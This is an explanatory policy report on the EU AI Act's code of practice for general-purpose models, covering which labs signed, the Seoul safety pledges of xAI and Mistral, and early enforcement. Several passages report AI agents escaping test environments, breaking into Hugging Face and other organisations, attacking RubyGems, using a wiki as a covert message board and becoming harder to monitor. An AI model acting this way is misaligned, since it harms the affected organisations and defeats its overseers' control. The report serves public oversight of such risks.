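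SSI had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

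On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, expected the company's first model by early the following week, but no launch followed. The article also reported speculation that people close to Sutskever were already testing a model in secret. Even if they were, private testing is not the same as supplying a model commercially in the EU.

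SSI therefore has no provider's duties under the AI Act. It could still sign the code as a "potential future provider", and a few companies with no known model have signed. Signing would place almost no burden on SSI now, but its absence is weak evidence of its attitude to regulation. It has passed up some easy publicity, which is consistent with how little it publishes.

Its position exposes a limit of the Act, whose duties start only when a model reaches the market. Zhang Ying called this a structural loophole in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Zhang's example was an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was still testing the model internally, so it was unclear whether the Act's duties covered it.

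OpenAI sells other models in the EU and has signed the code, so the AI Office at least has regular dealings with it. SSI could train a far more capable system than any on the market without having to tell the AI Office anything, as long as it didn't release the system. A voluntary signature from SSI would matter most in this situation, because the Safety and Security chapter includes tests during training and a decision on whether to continue development. But SSI could withdraw before those commitments became inconvenient.

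How long this lasts depends on what SSI releases first. Sutskever said in November 2025 that even a lab aiming straight for superintelligence would probably release it gradually. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) gives a 40% chance that SSI will release nothing by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that it will release a research paper or demonstration first. Neither would normally make SSI a provider. The remaining 30% is for a hosted model, a consumer product or a commercial or government partnership, any of which could make SSI a provider if SSI offered it in the EU.

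### Thinking Machines Lab may already be over the threshold

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in 2025. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) gives 15 July as the date the company placed Inkling on the EU market. The company is therefore a provider under the EU AI Act, and the Act's duties have applied to Inkling since that day.

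The more interesting question is whether Inkling has systemic risk. According to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, the model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and was the product of training on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the rule of thumb applied above to Mistral's models, this took about

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

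or 11% more than the threshold.

An 11% margin is too small for such a rough formula to settle the matter. But if the 45 trillion tokens don't include the later stages of training, the real total is higher. Thinking Machines could also argue that Inkling is no more dangerous than existing models, since the company says Inkling isn't the strongest model available, open or closed. It would have to make that argument to the Commission.

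Inkling has the open Apache 2.0 licence, so Thinking Machines would probably qualify for the open-source exemption if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. If the model is above it, the company would lose the exemption and also take on the duties of Article 55.

Thinking Machines has appointed EDPO, a firm that represents foreign companies in the EU, as its authorised representative, which suggests that it took the European rules seriously. Article 54 of the Act requires a representative for open-source models only if they have systemic risk. The company may have been cautious, or it may have expected Inkling to count as a model with systemic risk.

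The first version of its training summary is also dated the same day as the release, whereas Black Forest Labs, a full signatory, took about two weeks to produce one for FLUX 3. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026) gave the document 87% for transparency and 81% for usefulness on its general criteria, but only 46% for the clarity of the section that identifies the provider and the model.

The company's other documents are less detailed. Willison found that the model card was much shorter than is usual for an American lab and that the separate documentation on training data contained almost nothing of interest. Thinking Machines Lab says in its *Training Data Documentation* that it began collecting data in 2025, filters out low-quality material and uses synthetic data. This is too general to help a rightsholder. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported more specifically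 that the company used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

Thinking Machines followed Inkling with a smaller model, Inkling-Small, at the end of July. It uses 12 billion parameters at a time, so training it on the same 45 trillion tokens as Inkling would take about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. But the company is already training more powerful successors to Inkling, and it will be harder to avoid the question of whether those pose systemic risk.

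### Reflection AI released its first model after the list's date

Reflection AI, an American lab founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had no general-purpose model on offer when the Commission updated its list in September. According to FutureSearch, it opened early access to Beam on 5 October 2026 and put the weights of Beam 1.0 on Hugging Face on 16 October. In September Reflection was in much the same position as SSI, so its absence from the list can't show how it chose to deal with the Act once it had a product.

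Reflection very probably became a provider under the Act in October, unless it has kept European users out by some means other than the licence. The Act's recitals mention direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, and Beam's Apache 2.0 licence grants its permissions worldwide. Reflection's absence from the November list for the code on AI-generated content is weak evidence about the general-purpose code, because the content code mainly concerns companies that run AI products.

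Beam 1.0 has 501 billion parameters in total, but that figure alone doesn't show whether its training passed 10^25 operations. Like Inkling, Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token. If its training stayed below that threshold, signing would add little beyond the Copyright chapter.

Reflection's next model will probably exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The company confirmed in a technical report on 19 November that it was training a larger model, and FutureSearch estimates that it pays $150 million a month for SpaceX's Colossus data centre. At the rental price of $3 an hour used above for Black Forest Labs, that would pay for about 18 training runs of 10^25 operations every month. Signing before the larger model is ready would give Reflection a known route to compliance.

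### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

The two Chinese labs have had longer to decide. Both were founded in 2023 and had models in use around the world before the code existed, so timing doesn't explain why they haven't signed.

European companies use these models. Zhang reported in Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Zhang also cited a *Financial Times* report that businesses from Silicon Valley to Europe were giving some of their work to models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 added to the appeal of lower prices by making models that companies could run on their own hardware look safer.

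The labs' obligations under the Act vary by model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to make it comply. V4 came out in 2026 and had no such delay. A lab doesn't need an EU representative for a model that qualifies for the open-source exemption, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Zhang wrote instead that advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties, whether or not they are open source, but a model's size alone doesn't trigger those duties. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate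 such a model as posing systemic risk. Newer models from both labs may be closer to the threshold.

Zhang's article is mainly about the code on AI-generated content, which no Chinese model developer had signed by early August; Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned company mentioned by name. It describes a dilemma that also applies to the general-purpose code. Committing to European rules might bring a lab into conflict with Chinese restrictions on sending advanced model weights abroad, but holding back means facing higher compliance costs in Europe and losing its say in how the rules develop.

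The worry about weights is less convincing for models that anyone can already download. A more plausible difficulty is that the Chinese authorities might not want a foreign regulator to have a Model Report on an advanced Chinese model, though the chapter's exception for national security law could help. But staying out of the code doesn't solve this problem, because the AI Office can also demand information from non-signatories.

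A simpler possibility is that these labs would gain too little from signing. Much of the code's value is a smoother relationship with the AI Office, and a lab with no European staff or assets may not expect to deal with the office much. It may also doubt that the Commission could collect a fine. Neither lab's absence from the list shows which explanation applies.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, that Meta wouldn't sign it. *AI Act* (2026), an article by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reproduces the post. Kaplan argued that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe and hold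 back European companies that wanted to build on them.

The complaint about scope is the strongest of these, since some measures are hard to derive from Article 55. But Kaplan didn't name any, so readers had to work out which ones Meta could not accept.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta would have more guidance as a signatory. Meta might reply that terms such as "acceptable" risk are vague, and that a company that signs can be accused of breaking a promise as well as a law. That is a real drawback, but a signatory can leave if it finds the Office's interpretation unreasonable.

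Kaplan's prediction about development in Europe is an argument against the Act rather than the code, and the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. To support the prediction, he cited the letter in which European companies had asked for a pause. But Mistral accepted the code even though its chief executive had signed that letter.

Others objected to the code's status rather than its contents. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence that companies were not literally forced, but Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave companies reason to feel some pressure. UGGC Avocats, by contrast, called it regrettable, in a way, that the code was voluntary.

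Meta was still not on the list in September 2026, almost fourteen months after Kaplan's post. It has signed the much narrower code on AI-generated content, in the section for generative AI providers, so it doesn't reject voluntary European codes on principle. Signing that code is compatible with everything Kaplan wrote.

Meta has not ignored the Act either. AIAL gave Meta's training summary for Muse Spark the same grades as the Claude Opus 5 summary from Anthropic, which signed the whole code.

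### Refusal and silence

Because Meta refused openly, outsiders can compare Kaplan's claims with the text of the code, ask Meta which measures it rejects, and notice if it later adopts them. If Meta did sign, it would have to explain what had changed. A lab that has not signed and has not said why avoids this scrutiny. It can sign later without contradicting itself, or never sign and leave people to assume whatever reason they prefer.

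A lab's silence does not imply a refusal like Meta's. A young lab may have a small legal team that put the compulsory work first, and Thinking Machines' punctual summary fits that explanation well. It may be waiting to see how the AI Office treats companies that have not signed. It may also have decided that so few obligations apply to its small open-weight model that there was little to sign up to.

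A missing signature becomes more informative the longer a lab has had to sign and the more capable its models become. Thinking Machines had been a provider for only eight weeks when the Commission updated its list, while DeepSeek and Moonshot had been able to sign for more than a year. A lab with a model trained using well over 10^25 operations can no longer say that the Safety and Security chapter is irrelevant to it, and customers and regulators have better grounds to ask what it does instead.

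Non-signatories explain their compliance measures to the AI Office in private, so newer labs may have given explanations that are not public. When the Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the commissioner responsible did not say which companies received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

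## The Seoul summit pledges of xAI and Mistral AI

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, almost fourteen months before the Commission published the code, xAI and Mistral AI promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. The promise was not legally binding. xAI published an unfinished draft by the agreed deadline, then missed its own deadline for finishing it. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework.

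### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The first such summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. xAI and Mistral were then each about a year old.

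Every signatory agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under its eight numbered paragraphs, a company undertakes to

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
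- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy that model at all;
- keep improving its ability to do all this, and give the people responsible enough resources;
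- tell the public how it is carrying out these promises, and how outsiders such as governments and academics take part.

A company might decide, for example, that a model guiding a novice through making a nerve agent would be an intolerable risk. It would then specify in its framework which test results would reveal that ability and which safeguards it would add. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to shelve the model.

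Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The pledges cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies. That argument is harder to make against the duty to publish a framework, since the text gives every signatory the same deadline.

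The text names nobody to check the frameworks and sets no penalty for a company that fails to publish one. Companies are supposed to share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only as appropriate. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Supporters treated the commitments as a first step. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said in the British announcement that they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the code's safety chapter, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments.

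Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The magazine had reason to ask, because four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the government test their models before release, and Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide this access.

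### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

xAI dated its draft framework 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. On paper this met the Seoul deadline. But xAI expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which left out both the Grok models that people were already using and any that the company was then building.

The draft also set no thresholds. xAI listed tests of dangerous knowledge and put an X in place of each threshold, with an example in brackets. It said it would choose the tests and set the thresholds in a later version. The table gives four of the example thresholds, along with the scores of existing models that xAI quoted for comparison.

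| Test | Example limit for Grok | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology problems | 15% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% |

These limits would have been demanding, because xAI would have needed safeguards that made Grok do worse on dangerous questions than models already in use. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok stayed within the limits. But it added that it might still release a model that was risky on one test if the expected benefits outweighed the risk, for instance if the model's hacking skills helped defenders more than attackers. The Seoul text has no such exception and allows a company to go ahead only if the remaining risks stay below its thresholds.

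xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". Besides the limit on lying that it kept in the August version, it proposed testing whether the model valued power or resisted changes to its values. It also planned to make specific people responsible for each major risk and to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously. It said it would temporarily shut down a system that was making a catastrophe materially more likely. It did not promise anywhere in the framework to stop developing a model that it could not make safe, which is the strongest of the Seoul commitments.

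xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. That made the deadline 10 May 2025, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days later that the company had missed it. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that monitors technology companies, had drawn attention to the lapse. The finished framework of 20 August was 102 days late.

By then the example limits on dangerous knowledge were gone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's figures for cybersecurity. xAI had broken no firm rule, since the figures were only examples and the draft may not have covered Grok 4. But under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, and xAI had no threshold to assess its models against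 for over six months after the deadline.

### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, which was set for the Paris AI summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, covers twenty companies, four of which had joined since Seoul. Twelve had published a framework, counting xAI's draft. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

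Mistral was still among the companies without a framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. June 2026 is the latest date covered by the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Mistral does not appear to have explained the omission. Its best defence would be that its models were not at the frontier, so it had no severe risks to manage, which may well have been true in early 2025. But Cohere and Naver were not leading the field either, and both published frameworks. Mistral could have made the same point in a page or two and said which abilities in a future model would change its assessment.

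xAI's draft was poor, but it gave outsiders something to work with. They could criticise the tests, notice when the company missed its own date, and compare the draft with the final version. Mistral offered nothing that anyone could check in this way.

### How outsiders scored the two labs

The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment, including xAI, Mistral and Meta. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Meta fell short despite having published a framework, so publication alone did not satisfy the watchdog. The grades depend on its judgement of how good each policy was, but the finding that Mistral fell short requires little judgement.

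SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made a more detailed assessment. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The scores reflect only what a company wrote in its framework, and vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones.

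The table shows xAI's results. The last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, so it shows what a company could reach by copying its competitors.

| Area | xAI | Median of twelve companies | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 16% | 20% | 75% |
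| Overall | 16% | 18% | 54% |

xAI was better at describing dangers than at saying what it would do about them. It came second only to Meta for risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm, but it had the lowest score of all twelve for treating risks. That category includes security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release.

The low scores don't prove that companies broke the Seoul commitments, since the researchers deliberately measured them against a higher standard. The highest scorer, Anthropic, reached only 34%. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a possible source of bias, though the researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score. Cohere ranked last with 8%, but Mistral, which had done less, was not ranked because it had no framework to assess.

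The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, only one of which was about the Seoul commitments. xAI and Mistral both received an F overall, with 0.65 and 0.33 points respectively on a scale where an A is worth 4. For safety frameworks alone, xAI received a D and Mistral an F. The institute criticised xAI for having no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. It collected its evidence before xAI's framework of 30 June 2026, so the criticism applies to earlier versions.

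xAI and Mistral did not consistently score higher than companies that had not signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, scored 0.87, higher than both. DeepSeek, which also did not sign, scored 0.47, higher than Mistral. These are overall safety grades, however, and a company can score poorly for reasons unrelated to the pledge. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered the institute's survey, so they may also have lost credit for practices they had not made public.

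### The White House commitments of 2023

The mixed record after Seoul is consistent with that of an earlier set of promises. In 2023, leading AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and sixteen eventually signed. Neither xAI nor Mistral was among them, so the signatories' record is evidence about pledges in general.

In 2025, researchers used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

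A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and the researchers could only credit measures they could see. The differences between companies are more informative. Under the same pledge, which carried no penalties, OpenAI disclosed a great deal and some others very little.

### New Delhi and the White House accord

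By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments were asking quite different things of companies. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India, Singh describes how the summits began at Bletchley with the existential risks of frontier AI and later turned to AI's real-world effects.

The Indian government announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit. Fortune (2026) reported that global and Indian companies had signed on to two core promises. The first was to work together on evidence about how people use AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, this evidence would support policymaking. The government had jobs in mind, among other subjects. The second promise concerned evaluations in different languages and contexts, such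 as whether a model that works well in English also gives a Tamil-speaking farmer sound advice.

At least one newer lab joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* named Sarvam, an Indian company founded in 2023 that trains its own language models, and Soket, another Indian developer. It is not established whether xAI or Mistral took part. Joining would be weak evidence of how they approach severe risks, since neither of the two promises in the commitments involves risk thresholds or holding back a dangerous model.

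xAI did join a later voluntary agreement that is closer in subject to Seoul. In September 2026 six technology executives signed a White House accord on safety standards for increasingly powerful AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed xAI among the signatories and described commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. It also reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

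### The Seoul commitments and the code compared

The Seoul commitments and the code's Safety and Security chapter involve much the same work. Under both, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, tests its models against that standard, and proceeds only if they meet it. The chapter describes this work in far more detail, and companies that follow it report the results to a regulator.

The Seoul pledges require more than the code in one respect, public disclosure. Signatories had to publish their frameworks, so anyone could see that Mistral had not, whereas the code requires even a public summary only in some cases.

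Unlike the Code, the Seoul commitments also cover frontier models that a company offers only outside the EU.

| Point | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety and Security chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Models with systemic risk |
| Risks | Severe risks, which the company identifies | Four named risks, plus others the lab identifies |
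| Thresholds | The company sets them and explains its choice | The lab sets measurable tiers, with a safety margin |
| If the risk is too high | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The lab does not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | The company considers the results "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators normally test the model |
| Publication | A public framework, without sensitive details | Full documents for the AI Office, public summaries only if necessary |
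| Deadline | Framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, Model Report by the day of release |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | None in the code itself, but the Commission can impose fines under the AI Act |
| Exit | No procedure, though a company must publicly explain changes in its approach | Withdrawal at any time, but the Act still applies |

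## How signatories and non-signatories have fared under enforcement

In the first four months of enforcement, signing the code did not visibly protect any company from scrutiny by the AI Office. The Commission has named only two companies that received formal requests for information, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both signed the whole code. By 6 December 2026, it had announced no fines and no findings that a provider had broken the rules for general-purpose models. The clearest benefit for signatories so far is regular contact with the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce.

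### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the signatory taskforce on 30 January 2026 and chairs it. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that members discuss how to apply the code, can comment on guidance documents, and may hear what the regulator expects of them. The taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it met on 13 and 27 March and held its fourth meeting on 17 July.

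CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* summarises the July meeting. One subject was how labs can use information about a model's behaviour after release to improve their risk assessments. For example, a lab's tests might show that a model reliably refuses to help with fraud, while records of actual use show that criminals have got round the refusals.

The members also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which some labs include in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a lab change its safety approach if a competitor releases a highly capable model that could be unsafe. The danger is that each lab that relaxes its approach gives another lab a reason to do the same. The AI Office said labs should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. This guidance matters because the Safety and Security chapter doesn't forbid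 labs from raising their own risk thresholds.

On copyright, the AI Office expects signatories to publish information about their crawlers and to let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. In August, Mistral AI's training summary still didn't identify its crawlers.

Membership in the taskforce is optional, though Werner reported in February that most signatories had joined. The European Commission publishes the list of members in the taskforce's rulebook, the Vademecum. It is unclear whether xAI is on the list. xAI would have an obvious interest in the discussion of marginal risk, but it did not sign the chapter that covers crawlers.

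A company outside the taskforce can still read the AI Office's meeting summaries. It would know the Office's view of marginal-risk clauses, but it couldn't dispute that view at the meetings or ask there how it applies to the company's own framework.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, of two kinds, on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler described supervision before that date as very cooperative.

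The first, on safety and security, went to some providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access labs give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether labs run models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

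These subjects closely match the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory that had followed the chapter would find most of the answers in its Framework and Model Reports, which the AI Office should already have. A non-signatory might have to assemble the answers for the first time. This is probably the best practical argument for signing, although only signatories that have kept their commitments benefit.

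The second strand, on copyright and training data, covered more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Signing the code would therefore not have prevented a company from being contacted.

Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the whole code but may still have met the first criterion, because researchers believe that some of their models still lack a summary. The Commission may have taken a different view of which models need one.

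Companies have to answer a formal request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. The Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Which companies received requests

Virkkunen said the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. Cornelißen cited the news agency Agence Europe, which similarly reported that most recipients were companies without informal contact with the AI Office.

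This could be an indirect benefit of signing, since signatories can talk to the Office through the taskforce. But a company can work well with the Office without signing, and a signatory can still ignore the Office's emails. Neither account mentions signing as a reason for leaving a company out.

The numbers show only that at least nine of the 31 or more recipients of requests were not signatories, since the Commission's list had 22 companies, counting xAI. The true number is probably higher, because it is unlikely that every signatory received a request.

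The Commission at first named no recipients. Virkkunen said in an October interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies' names are not public. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are plausible candidates, but so are older companies such as Alibaba. Euractiv asked Mistral in August whether the Commission had contacted it and got no immediate answer. No newer lab has been publicly identified as a recipient.

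xAI would be the most useful case to know about. By the Commission's own account of how it treats signatories, xAI should have an easier time on safety and face more questions on copyright. If the Commission published the list of recipients for each strand, outsiders could check whether this happened.

xAI's best-known dispute with the Commission falls under another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cited an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission is investigating whether X met its duties as a platform. Signing one chapter of the code gives xAI no defence in that case, and signing all three wouldn't have either.

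### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of their testing environments and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had done the same to three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. If the two companies were among those spared in August, their close dialogue with the Office delayed the formal requests by only weeks.

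In November, according to Uuk, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

As full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to supply much of this in their incident reports and updated Model Reports. The follow-up questions suggest that the Office was not satisfied with what it received, though it may also have been asking about changes the companies were still making.

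On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But it's less clear that the article applies to a model the company has not yet released.

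The code deals with the problem more directly, because its safety chapter covers tests during training and isolated computing environments. The Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the code, but it could use a signatory's promises as evidence of what a responsible lab should have done. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the code, may therefore be easier to hold to account than a lab that did not sign.

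A fine is unlikely to come quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August and cover a company's access to the case file and its written response to preliminary findings. The Commission has said that a company's signature may reduce a fine, but no company has yet been able to test this.

### OpenAI's incident reports

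OpenAI's record shows how hard it can be to decide what to report. Article 55 leaves room for argument about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Three cases from 2026 had different outcomes.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

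On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Hennis (2026) suggested in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required one.

On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

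| Incident | Formal report | Whether the Act required one |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, according to Herbosch |
| Use of the wiki in Graz | Yes | Perhaps not, according to Hennis |
| Attack on RubyGems | None when the Commission commented in September | Unclear |

This seems the wrong way round, since an attack on a service that programmers rely on sounds more serious than messages on a wiki. OpenAI may have had a good reason, for instance if the attack did little damage, but the public record doesn't contain one.

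OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki incident weeks before the company confirmed it, according to a report that Cornelißen cited. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the incident report arrived. Without that date, and without agreement on whether the incident was serious, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the code's deadlines.

Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. Newer labs with systemic-risk models therefore need staff who can establish what a model did, decide whether the incident was serious, and explain the remedy while the facts are still coming in. OpenAI still left a gap, even though it has far more people for this work than most young companies.

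### Whether the AI Office can verify what labs report

Critics argue that the AI Office depends too much on what companies say about themselves. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they urged the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

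Training compute matters especially for newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, whose largest models may be above the threshold for systemic risk. The labs know the exact totals. If a lab undercounted and the AI Office didn't check, the lab could avoid all of Article 55, and its signature on the safety chapter would have no practical effect.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even an honest report contains judgements that look like technical facts. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused.

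If a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails 50, OpenAI's method gives it a score of 50% because it counts refusals as successes. A lab that counts refusals as failures would report 30%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but a regulator comparing two labs' results needs to know which method each used. Martino Lena proposed that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, so that every provider has to explain its decisions.

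This is a fair criticism of the code. More inspectors alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still be checking each lab against a standard that the lab had largely written.

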